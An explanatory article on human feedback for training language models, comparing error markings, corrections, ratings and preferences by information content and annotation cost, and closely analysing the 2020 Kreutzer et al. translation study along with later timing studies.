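# Learning from human error markings instead of corrections

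## The forms of human feedback on generated text

People give feedback on a language model's output so that developers can train the model to do better. A person may write the text the model should have produced, correct the model's text, mark the words that are wrong, or judge the output as a whole. These forms of feedback differ in how much work they take and how precisely they identify what should change.

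A machine translation model translated the English sentence "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population" into German as "Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara". The verb is wrong, since "starb" means "died", and the ending is ungrammatical because an article is missing before "Hazara". The example comes from *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), in which annotators marked errors in some translations of TED talks and corrected others.

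### How a model writes and learns

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can choose from, about 30,000 in the case of this translation model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the input and whatever it has written so far. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either by searching for the most likely sequence or by drawing at random. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the steps:

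$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_T$ is the last, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, called the log-likelihood of the text. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters to increase the log-likelihood of example texts. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as translating talks.

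Maximum likelihood training requires a text worth imitating. Often developers have only a judgement of the model's output, so they use reinforcement learning instead. The model generates an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. The reward can come from a person, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's judgements.

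### What the person does and what the model receives

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes and colleagues, defines human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a response, such as a number, a ranking, a list of errors, or a comment. This definition excludes the oldest form of supervision, in which the person never looks at the model's output.

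To produce a reference, the translator reads the English and writes a German sentence from scratch. For the example, the reference in the dataset is "Er tötete 63% der Hazara-Bevölkerung". This gives the model a complete text to imitate, but the text differs from the model's attempt both at the wrong verb and in places where the attempt was fine, such as "63%" instead of "63 Prozent".

In a **correction, or post-edit**, the person deletes, inserts and replaces words in the model's output until it is acceptable. A light correction would be "Er tötete 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung der Hazara", with one word replaced and one added. The model again receives a complete text, but this one is much closer to its own output.

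In an **error marking**, the person clicks on the wrong words or drags across a wrong phrase, and supplies no replacement. If the annotator marks "starb", the model receives its own sentence back with one word labeled wrong and six labeled acceptable, but it isn't shown the replacement, "tötete". The missing article can't be marked, because there is no word to click on. Kreutzer and colleagues use this sentence to show that markings cannot record an omission or a wrong word order. An annotator could mark "Hazara" instead, but that would label a correct word as wrong. Professional evaluators use a richer version, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which each marked span also gets a category and a severity. Under MQM, "starb" would probably count as a major accuracy error.

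To give a **rating**, a person reads the translation and scores it, for example two points out of five. The model receives only this score, which doesn't show which parts of the translation are wrong. A thumbs-up button is a rating with two values.

A **pairwise preference** requires a second output. If the model also produced "Er tötete 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara", most people would prefer it, and the model would receive only the order of the two. The preferred output still has a faulty ending. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown. Some interfaces let annotators rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before they train a reward model.

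Ratings and preferences are quality judgements, and preferences became the standard feedback for training large language models. Lambert attributes this to the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He lists token-level feedback among the alternatives that developers have pursued in less detail, because it gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect.

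### How much information each form can carry

Counting bits gives a rough comparison of the forms. A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits. A preference between two 20-word outputs therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point rating of one such output carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

A marking amounts to 20 yes-or-no answers. If a tenth of the words are wrong, most of the answers are predictable, and the average information in each is the binary entropy:

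$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The error markings on the output carry about 9 bits, or somewhat less in practice, since errors tend to cluster. A correction also locates the errors, and it includes the replacements. Each replacement word, chosen from a vocabulary of 30,000, adds $\log_2 30{,}000 \approx 15$ bits, so a correction that replaces two words carries roughly 40 bits. A 20-word reference could carry 300 bits.

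The difference between marking an error and replacing it is easiest to see with a single word. In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel considers a model that has to complete "The sky is". If the model is shown the word "blue", it gains $-\log p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had given that word. If it learns only that its own guess was wrong, it gains at most the binary entropy of $p$, and an untrained model might have to make around 100,000 wrong guesses before reaching "blue".

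All of these figures are upper bounds, and some are much too high for a trained model. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that naming a token takes about 16 bits with the vocabularies of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The figure drops to about 11 once a model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the context well. The figure for the German verb drops in the same way, since a model that already gave "tötete" a probability of 0.3 gains less than 2 bits from seeing it.

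Bits also don't measure usefulness. Changing "63 Prozent" to "63%" carries as many bits as many real repairs do, yet it fixes nothing. A mark on the wrong word carries as many bits as a mark on the right one. Ord illustrates the general point with internet text. The exact wording of a hasty comment is worth very little, while success or failure at a task nearly always matters to that task. Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), uses the same idea to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. In this account, predicting every next token provides a lot of information about an objective that nobody much cares about, while a reward provides a little information about the right one. Millidge labels the account speculative, but an experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* fits it.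 The experimenters trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which is at most 320,000 bits if every attempt yields one. Updating a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as updating the entire model.

The limit of one bit per output is also a design choice. In a comment reproduced in *sft v rl* (2025), Susan Zhang attributes the limit to the habit of giving a whole sequence a single binary reward. If individual tokens are rewarded instead, as when a person marks errors, the information can grow with the length of the text.

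### One training objective for all of them

Different as they look to the annotator, the forms can enter training through one formula, the weighted likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training maximises $L$ (many papers write this as minimising $-L$). A positive weight $w_t$ pushes the probability of token $y_t$ up, a negative weight pushes it down, and a zero weight drops the token from the sum. Kinds of feedback differ in the text $y$ that the model trains on and in the weights.

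| Feedback | Text trained on | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The person's own text | 1 on every token |
| Correction | The corrected output | 1 on every token |
| Error marking | The model's output | One value on unmarked tokens, a lower one on marked tokens |
| Rating | The model's output | The same value on every token, set by the rating |
| Preference | Both outputs | Positive throughout the preferred output, negative throughout the other |

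*Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer and Riezler, 2019) writes corrections and markings as one gradient of this kind. The same formula also covers a model that trains on its own output without human help, and skipping an example, where every weight is zero. For the preference row, the exact size of the weights depends on the method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives these sizes for several methods of learning from preferences and rewards, treating each method as a data source plus a coefficient on every token.

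The formula is now a common way to describe the training of large models. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for everything from pretraining on raw text to reinforcement learning. Every training example is a string of tokens, each with its own weight. Tokens of a human demonstration get weight 1 and tokens of the prompt get 0. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and every token of a correct attempt gets weight $1/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each token in those four gets weight 4, and tokens in the other twelve get 0.

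Weights that vary within a single text are also common now, though they rarely come from people. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every $w_t$ to 1, as *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) notes, and so treats all tokens as equally informative. Newer methods compute the weights from the model's own predictions. One method, described in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), makes each weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell_t/\tau)$, where $\ell_t$ is the token's loss, $-\log p$, and $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. Tokens to which the model assigns very low probability therefore count for less. Human markings can also set these weights, using knowledge that the model may not have.

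The choice of weights for a marking matters. In the German sentence, using 1 for unmarked words and 0 for marked ones reinforces "Er", "63", "Prozent" and the other unmarked words, but does not discourage "starb". The bad verb also stays in the context, so the model is trained to write "63" after "Er starb". Kreutzer and colleagues found it better to use 0.5 and −0.5, which lowers the probability of "starb". Since the probabilities at each step sum to one, other words have to gain, and each is pushed up roughly in proportion to the probability it already had. If "tötete" was the second most likely word, it gains most. If its probability was very low, another wrong verb may replace "starb". A correction does not depend on the model's second choice, because it puts "tötete" directly into the text.

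With a rating, all seven words get the same weight. If a low score leads to a negative weight, training lowers the probability of "63" and "Prozent" along with "starb", although the model translated the number correctly. These undeserved penalties tend to cancel out only over many rated sentences, as the number also turns up in good translations. Working out which parts of an output deserve credit or blame for its overall quality is called credit assignment. An annotator who marks errors does much of this by hand, which removes some of the noise that a rating leaves in the training signal.

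### Measuring translations and agreement

To compare forms of feedback, researchers need a score for the translations that a fine-tuned model produces. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, tested against human judgement, measures overlap with one or more human reference translations. For sequences of $n$ words, the precision $p_n$ is the share of sequences in the output that also occur in a reference, and a repeated sequence counts no more often than it occurs in any single reference. BLEU combines the precisions for one to four words and penalises short outputs:

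$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, and higher is better.

Translation Edit Rate (TER) counts edits instead, so a lower score is better. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the smallest number of edits that turns the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words to another place. Each edit counts as 1, and punctuation marks are treated as words.

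Both scores depend heavily on the reference. The Hazara translation needs 5 edits to match the dataset's 6-word reference (counting "63%" as one word), a TER of 83%. It shares no two-word sequence with that reference, so its BLEU is 0, which is one reason to compute BLEU over a whole test set and not sentence by sentence. It needs only 2 edits to match the 9-word light correction, a TER of 22%, and its BLEU against that correction is about 38. Snover and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale when editors repaired the output of two Arabic-to-English systems. The average edit rate was 49.6% against four independent references and 33.5% against the repaired versions, so a good part of what these scores count as error is just different wording.

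For agreement between annotators the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between annotators who worked on the same items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if their values were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. To put markings and corrections on one scale, Kreutzer and colleagues first turn each annotation into the share of words that the annotator marked or changed. In the example, an annotator who marks only "starb" and one who marks only "Hazara" both score 1/7, so they agree completely by this measure, although they disagree about where the error is.

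## Marking compared with correcting: the 2020 translation study

Until 2020, researchers had studied error markings only in simulation. They compared a machine translation with a reference and treated mismatched words as marked errors. Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first study in which people did the marking. They measured how much work marking saves over correcting, and then trained the same translation model on both kinds of feedback.

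### Ten annotators and three tasks

Eight of the ten annotators studied translation or interpreting, and the other two studied computational linguistics. All were native German speakers with advanced English. Each received €100 for 2 to 4.5 hours of work.

Each annotator worked through 300 sentences from English TED talks, which a model had translated into German. They corrected the first 100 translations, marked errors in the next 100, and chose between correcting and marking for each of the last 100. They also annotated another 15 sentences repeatedly so the researchers could measure agreement. The interface showed the English sentences one at a time, in their original order, with their translations. The annotators had no video or full transcript, and they could not use dictionaries or go back to an earlier sentence.

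The researchers split each of 30 talks into a beginning, a middle and an end, and assigned each part to a different annotation mode, so all three modes covered the same talks. No annotator saw the same talk twice. The researchers excluded sentences where the model's translation matched the reference exactly, which left 1,035 sentences for correcting, 1,042 for marking and 1,043 for free choice. All 3,120 annotated sentences are available for non-commercial use in Heidelberg University's *HumanMT* dataset.

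| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Share of words marked or changed | 12.5% | 26.1% |
| Sentences left untouched | 273 (26.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Annotators' agreement with themselves (alpha) | 0.522 | 0.820 |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.201 | 0.542 |

### Time and effort

Correcting a sentence took about 5 times as long as marking one. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths, correcting took 42 seconds longer. If both figures hold, marking took roughly 10 seconds a sentence and correcting a little over 50. Correcting also took 42 more clicks and keystrokes (the matching number is a coincidence). Given the rates per character, this implies about 2 actions to mark a typical sentence and about 44 to correct it.

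Sentence length explained most of the remaining variation in time. The number of actions per character depended more on who was annotating. Time also varied by subject, with talks on physics among the slowest and talks on diseases among the quickest. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the model's training data or the annotators' knowledge might explain this.

In their conclusion they put the saving at "several orders of magnitude", far more than they measured. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Marking needed a twentieth of the actions that correcting did, which is a little over one order of magnitude, and a fifth of the time, which is less than one. Time matters more to anyone paying annotators by the hour.

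Even the factor of five may be somewhat too high, because everyone corrected before marking. The annotators had already corrected 100 sentences when they marked their first, so they knew the interface and the mistakes this model tends to make. Fatigue would have slowed them down instead, and the two effects cannot be separated because everyone worked in the same order. Practice probably does not explain most of the gap, since even an experienced annotator has to type a correction. The last 100 sentences would allow a cleaner comparison, because the annotators used both modes there after the same amount of practice. Kreutzer and colleagues kept detailed logs but do not report separate timings for that part.

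### What the annotators changed

When correcting, the annotators changed about twice the share of words that they flagged when marking. They marked nothing in about a quarter of the translations, but left only 3 of 1,035 unchanged when correcting. The model's translations were of similar quality in both sets, so the annotators must have edited many sentences in which they would have marked nothing.

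Some of these edits were unnecessary. The model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", using a word for "thick" that suits a book better than a forest. The annotator rightly replaced it with a form of "dicht" (dense), but also rewrote the opening as "Es handelte sich um", a longer way to say "it was". A model trained on this correction learns the unnecessary change as well as the necessary one.

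Corrections also left errors in place. The model turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano", which remained after correction. In another talk the speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The model translated "today" as if it described when the speaker looked, and the annotator followed this misreading and changed the word to "täglich" ("daily"). Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Annotators could not detect some other errors without the rest of the talk. "I am a nomadic artist" needs a feminine noun in German if the speaker is a woman, but the sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender.

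Missing context affects marking as well. Omissions, like the article in the Hazara sentence, stay unmarked. The marking also does not show that the model dropped "ordinarily" from "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife". The annotators asked for a way to mark omissions and passages that need reordering.

The true share of faulty words is probably between the two rates, because the 12.5% leaves out omissions and ordering errors and the 26.1% includes changes made only for taste.

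### Agreement

Annotators agreed with each other much less when marking errors than when correcting them, which Kreutzer and colleagues call perhaps surprising. Individual annotators were also less consistent in marking than in correcting when they saw the same sentence again.

Part of the gap comes from the measure. An average sentence had about 17 words, of which annotators marked 2, so most scores lie close together near zero. The chance disagreement that alpha divides by is therefore small, and a difference of one word lowers alpha considerably. In her doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer (2020) makes a similar point about the difference in editing rates and adds that the measure ignores insertions, which only corrections can contain. The measure compares only how much people changed, so the alpha of 0.542 for corrections is no evidence that two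 annotators would write the same German sentence. With only 15 repeated sentences, none of these values is very precise.

The lower self-consistency is harder to attribute to the measure alone. Annotators correcting a sentence have some guidance on when to stop, because the result has to read well. When marking, they have to decide how bad a word must be to count as an error, and that threshold can change over time.

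### Which mode the annotators preferred

When annotators could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, but 60% of them said in a questionnaire afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Payment may explain part of this difference. Everyone received the same €100, so those who marked more finished sooner and earned more per hour. Annotators may have chosen marking because it was quicker, even if correcting felt like better work.

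The annotators' most common strategy was to correct sentences that needed insertions or reordering, and to mark those in which single words were wrong. Marking a bad word meant they didn't have to find a better one. Kreutzer's counts fit this account. When annotators could choose between marking and correcting, they changed 30.2% of the words in the sentences they corrected, compared with 26.1% when they had to correct. But they did not apply the strategy uniformly. On the repeated sentences, agreement about which mode to use was at chance level, with an alpha of −0.008.

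Some later tools combine marking and correcting. *TranslationCorrect*, for example, shows translators predicted errors in an interface for correcting translations, and it exports annotations of the error spans for research.

### Training on the two kinds of feedback

The translation model was a four-layer recurrent network, an older design than the transformers in current language models. It had been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text, and fine-tuning was meant to adapt it to TED talks. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on the corrections and another on the markings, then tested both on the 1,043 free-choice sentences, scoring the output against the references. They chose the learning rate and other settings using another 2,385 sentences with references, more than twice the number of annotated sentences in either training set. Someone with only markings would have to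 choose these settings another way.

The researchers tried two weightings for the markings. One gives unmarked words a weight of 1 and marked words a weight of 0, as Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov had proposed in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). The other uses 0.5 and −0.5, which penalises marked words. The table also gives METEOR, an automatic score that can credit related word forms as well as exact matches. Higher is better, as with BLEU.

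| Fine-tuning data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Markings, weights 0 and 1 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Markings, weights −0.5 and 0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One weight per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
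| One weight per sentence, from markings | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Markings with a penalty matched the full set of corrections on TER and BLEU, and only the difference in METEOR was significant. One fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the markings, so that subset gives the fairest comparison by annotation time. Compared with it, markings gave a TER 0.5 points lower, a BLEU 0.5 points higher and the same METEOR.

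All the gains are small, however. The best models improved on the baseline by 1.2 TER points and 0.7 BLEU points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two kinds of feedback is a large part of the total improvement.

### How much of the gain came from the annotators

Kreutzer's thesis includes a control that is not in the paper. She fine-tuned the model on its own translations of the same sentences, without human feedback. This gives every token of the model's output a weight of 1 in the weighted likelihood formula. She also fine-tuned the model on the dataset's reference translations. Each cell below gives TER, BLEU and METEOR, in that order.

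| Fine-tuning text | Sentences set aside for correcting | Sentences set aside for marking |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own translations | 57.4 / 24.6 / 43.9 | 57.8 / 24.1 / 43.7 |
| The same translations with human feedback | 57.4 / 24.6 / 44.7 | 57.4 / 24.6 / 44.2 |
| References | 56.1 / 25.2 / 44.3 | 55.9 / 25.2 / 44.4 |

On the sentences set aside for correcting, training on the model's own uncorrected output improved TER and BLEU as much as training on the corrections did. The corrections, which took about 15 hours at 50 seconds a sentence, gave a larger gain only in METEOR. On the sentences set aside for marking, the model's own output accounted for 0.8 points of the 1.2-point improvement in TER. The markings accounted for the other 0.4 and added 0.5 points each to BLEU and METEOR.

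These last differences suggest that locating the errors helped the model, and Kreutzer takes them as confirmation. But the two sets of sentences differ by just as much on TER and BLEU when nobody annotates them, so in this experiment the choice of which thousand sentences to train on mattered about as much as whether anyone had marked them.

It is not obvious why a model should improve by training on its own translations, and Kreutzer calls the size of the effect surprising. One likely reason is that the translations were of talks, so training on them shifted the model towards the vocabulary and sentence patterns of talks, even where the wording was imperfect. Most of the wording was also right, since annotators marked only one word in eight as an error.

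The control also matters for the comparison at equal cost. Machine translations cost almost nothing, so a developer who can afford only 200 corrected translations could add 800 uncorrected ones to the training data. The model trained on one fifth of the corrections had no such addition, and it scored about the same on TER and BLEU as a model trained on 1,042 of its own translations. The study did not test a mix of corrected and uncorrected translations, which might have closed some of the gap to markings.

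Training on references lowered TER by more than twice as much as training on either markings or corrections. That overstates the references' advantage, because the test compares the output with references from the same source, and a model trained on such references picks up their style. Corrections stay close to the machine's wording, and the corrected sentences were only 2.1 BLEU points closer to the references than the raw translations were. Measured by METEOR, training on corrections worked slightly better than training on references.

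### Does it matter which words are marked?

Kreutzer and colleagues describe markings as precise credit assignment because they show the model which words are wrong. To test how much the location of the markings matters, they also trained a model on words marked at random. The model trained on human markings did better by 0.7 points of TER.

This test changes two things at once. The random procedure marked half of all words, whereas people marked an eighth. If the weights were again 0.5 and −0.5, the average weight on a word was

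$$\bar{w}_{\text{human}} = 0.875 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times (-0.5) = 0.375$$

$$\bar{w}_{\text{random}} = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

Training on human markings mostly reinforces the model's own output, and this reinforcement alone produced much of the gain in the control experiment. With random markings, rewards and penalties cancel out. The model trained on them may have done worse for this reason, and not because the marks were in the wrong places. Marking a random eighth of the words as errors would have been a better test of whether placement matters.

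An experiment in Kreutzer's thesis with other weights is consistent with this explanation. She tried eight pairs of weights and measured TER on two sets of sentences, using a different program from the one used for the main results. Seven of the pairs scored between 57.8 and 58.5, and their ranking changed from one set to the other. Weights of 10 for unmarked words and −0.1 for marked words, which give the errors almost no influence, did about as well as most. Only the pair 0.1 and −0.2, where the penalty was twice the reward, did worse than the others on both sets. The results are also noisy. Weights of 1 and −1 differ from 0.5 and −0.5 only in scale, yet the two pairs scored 58.5 and 57.9 on one set.

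The models trained with one weight per sentence in the main results test the value of error location more directly. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each annotation to a single number and gave every token in the sentence that weight, which keeps the information about how good a translation is but discards where the errors are. Compared with full markings, this worsened scores by 0.2 points of TER, 0.1 of BLEU and 0.4 of METEOR. Compared with full corrections, the reported scores did not change. Most of the measured benefit of marking words did not depend on locating the errors.

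How far these two rows can be trusted depends on a formula that the paper leaves ambiguous. It prints the weight for a sentence with markings as

$$\delta = \frac{\#\text{marked}}{\text{number of tokens in the output}}$$

The instructions told annotators to mark wrong words. If the marks are used that way, a 20-word translation with 6 errors gets a weight of 0.3 and a flawless one gets 0, so the model learns most from the worst translations. But the paper's section on training describes a teacher who marks the correct parts. The same two translations then get 0.7 and 1, which is a far more sensible signal. The thesis gives some support for this second reading, because a related experiment labels incorrect tokens 0, and adding up such labels would count the correct words. However, the matching formula for corrections has the number of "corrected" words in the numerator, which sounds like the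 words the annotator changed and so favors the first reading.

The released code could show which reading is right. The README of StatNLP's *Joey NMT*, the Heidelberg group's version of the translation toolkit, does not describe sentence weights, and the code for this study is in a separate branch. If the first reading is right, the good scores would be strange, because a model could put the most weight on its worst translations and still do almost as well as one with token-level markings. That would suggest that the weights hardly matter.

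### What human raters thought

Automatic scores penalise good translations that differ from the reference, so Kreutzer and colleagues also asked three bilingual raters to compare each fine-tuned model with the baseline. The raters saw 120 translations from each model. The percentages exclude cases where the two translations were identical.

| Fine-tuned on | Better than baseline | Equal | Worse | Better minus worse |
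|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 43.0% | 21.0% | 36.4% | 6.6 points |
| Corrections | 49.1% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 14.4 points |

The paper sums up these results as the share of translations at least as good as the baseline, which was 64% for markings and 65.2% for corrections. The two shares are close only because ties count as successes and the marking model had more ties. The correction model's margin of wins over losses was more than twice the marking model's.

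The sample is too small to settle which model is better. The thesis reports 300 comparisons. Even if each model had that many, its margin over the baseline would have a standard error of about 5 points, and somewhat more because several raters judged the same translations. The correction model's lead over the baseline is probably real, but the marking model's lead and the 8-point difference between the two models could be due to chance. Sentence-level TER slightly favors markings, with an improvement of 1.23 points compared with 0.96 for corrections. The data are therefore compatible with the paper's claim of comparable gains, but also with a real advantage for corrections that the automatic scores don't reflect.

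### When marking becomes the better use of time

The researchers also trained models on random subsets of 125 to 875 annotated sentences and plotted TER against total annotation time. Models trained on either kind of feedback improved with more data. Results from markings varied more but improved faster per hour of annotation. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, marking becomes more efficient than correcting after about 20,000 seconds (5.5 hours).

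That number is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. At 10 seconds each, all 1,042 markings took about 11,000 seconds, so the crossover would lie beyond the end of the marking data. But in the main results markings are already ahead at that point, since one fifth of the corrections took about the same time and produced a worse TER. With two runs per subset and differences of a few tenths of a point, the position of the crossover is little more than a guess. It is more believable that markings eventually overtake corrections, because corrections improve the model more per sentence but markings cover about five times as many sentences in the same time.

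The corrections had a clear advantage when the annotations were used for something other than fine-tuning the translator. Kreutzer trained a separate model on the human corrections to repair translations automatically, starting from multilingual BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. Applied to the baseline's output, the repair model reached a TER of 56.6 and a BLEU of 26.4, better than any model in the main results.

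A similar attempt to predict markings failed. The automatic marker labelled 87% of words correctly on held-out data, but people mark only about one word in eight, so a program that marked nothing would score about the same. The automatic marker was poor at finding errors, and its markings did not improve the translation model. Two of the three researchers later returned to human markings in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), in which a person marks the wrong words and a large language model replaces them.

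## How long annotations take and how far annotators agree

In the 2020 study, marking a translated sentence took a fifth as long as correcting it. The sentences had about 17 words, so they were quick to read but slow to retype. Annotators giving feedback on a large language model more often judge answers of several paragraphs, which they may have to check against a document. Marking errors in these answers saves much less time, at least compared with choosing a preferred answer.

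### Reading, judging and responding

Annotation time has three parts:

$$T = T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

Annotators spend their time reading, judging and responding. They read the output and whatever they need to understand it, such as a source sentence or a set of passages. Judging means deciding what is wrong, which can include looking things up. Responding means clicking or typing, and includes any search for better wording. Every form of feedback requires reading and judging, so the choice of form mainly changes the time spent responding.

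Marking a sentence took about 10 seconds in the 2020 study, including reading and judging it, so most of the 50 seconds that a correction took must have gone into writing the correction. If an annotator needs five minutes to read and check a long answer and another 20 seconds to mark ten errors in it, the job takes about 7% longer than giving a preference or rating, which needs only a click. Correcting the ten errors at 40 seconds each would add nearly seven minutes. On long texts, then, marking can take almost as little time as giving a preference and much less than correcting.

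Reading can take much of an annotator's time even when the text is short. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants rated how well captions described images, taking about 10 seconds per rating. Choosing between options was not clearly faster, and the paper's explanation is that reading the captions already took a significant part of the 10 seconds.

### Timings on longer answers

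Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowd workers to check a model's answers to factual questions against Wikipedia passages. Marking the errors in an answer took about 6 minutes per question, as did giving preferences between answers. A person took about 15 minutes to write an answer.

The marking and preference tasks each took 6 minutes. In the marking task, workers read one answer, marked each faulty stretch with one of five error types, and listed the passage sentences whose information was missing. They then wrote a corrected version, so the 6 minutes include a correction. In the preference task, they read four answers and compared all six pairs, which averages one minute per comparison. A developer who wanted only marks on one answer, or only one comparison, would pay for less than 6 minutes of work,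 but these timings don't show which would be cheaper. Workers in both tasks also saw a human-written answer, which probably made judging quicker.

The 15-minute figure comes from different annotators doing a harder task. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) trained 27 annotators to write answers of about 65 words to ambiguous questions. Each answer had to explain the ambiguity, include every valid short answer, and give a source passage for each fact the annotator added. The annotators spent some of the 15 minutes on research that had already been done for Wu and colleagues' workers.

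CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators read a document, a difficult question about it, and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds. When they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for each highlight, it took 455 seconds, 9% longer.

That difference is almost implausibly small. A pair of answers received about ten highlights with nearly four ticked reasons each, so the annotators would have made some 40 ticks in 36 extra seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people comparing two long answers already work out such reasons in their heads. If so, highlighting replaced some of the thinking that a preference requires. The highlights were also coarse, averaging about 80 words by the paper's counts. And the researchers dropped unusually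 long times to exclude breaks, which would also hide any tendency for marking to take far longer on difficult items.

Seven minutes seems to be a normal time for comparing two long answers carefully. The annotators for *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for judging long answers, also needed about 7 minutes per comparison. They first picked out the key information in a reference answer and then looked for it in both candidates.

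Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed a method between marking and correcting. The annotator finds the first unsuitable token and replaces it, usually by clicking on one of the model's own alternatives. The model then rewrites everything after that point, and the annotator reads on. On 21 image-description prompts, three annotators used this method, ordinary post-editing, and a ranking of four answers. Each prompt went through all three methods, with a different annotator for each.

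The median time per prompt was 330 seconds for token-level correction, 681 for post-editing and 336 for ranking, so ranking was about twice as fast as post-editing on this measure. The means were 516, 711 and 684 seconds, which put ranking only 4% ahead of post-editing. Ranking was quick on most prompts but very slow on a few hard ones, where the annotator had to work through four long answers. The median describes a typical prompt, but the cost of annotators paid by the hour depends on the mean. Ranking also left 10 of the 21 prompts without an answer good enough to train on.

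Token-level correction was faster than post-editing by both measures. One reason is that a mistake early in a description often recurs, and a post-editor has to fix every occurrence. With token-level correction, the model usually continues consistently after the first fix. Still, each annotator used each method on only seven prompts, and a single 40-minute session would add nearly two minutes to a mean. Each method also used different software, including one tool the researchers built, so the times compare the methods and their software together.

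| Study | Marking or token-level correction | Quality judgement | Post-editing or writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 6 min for one answer, including a corrected version | 6 min for six comparisons of four answers | 15 min to write an answer (other annotators) |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 455 s for two answers, including a preference | 419 s for one preference | – |
| Yang and colleagues, median (mean) | 330 s (516 s) for token-level correction | 336 s (684 s) to rank four answers | 681 s (711 s) to post-edit |

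### How professionals mark translation errors

Most timing data on error marking come from the evaluation of machine translation, where researchers use marks to rank systems. Under MQM, a trained annotator reads a document segment by segment and labels each error span with a category, such as accuracy/mistranslation or fluency/grammar, and a severity, major or minor. The core version has 8 categories and 36 subcategories. The annotator gives no overall score. A formula usually computes one from the marks, with higher numbers for worse translations:

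$$\text{MQM score} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

Some versions count a punctuation error as only 0.1. At the same error rate, a translation twice as long scores twice as badly.

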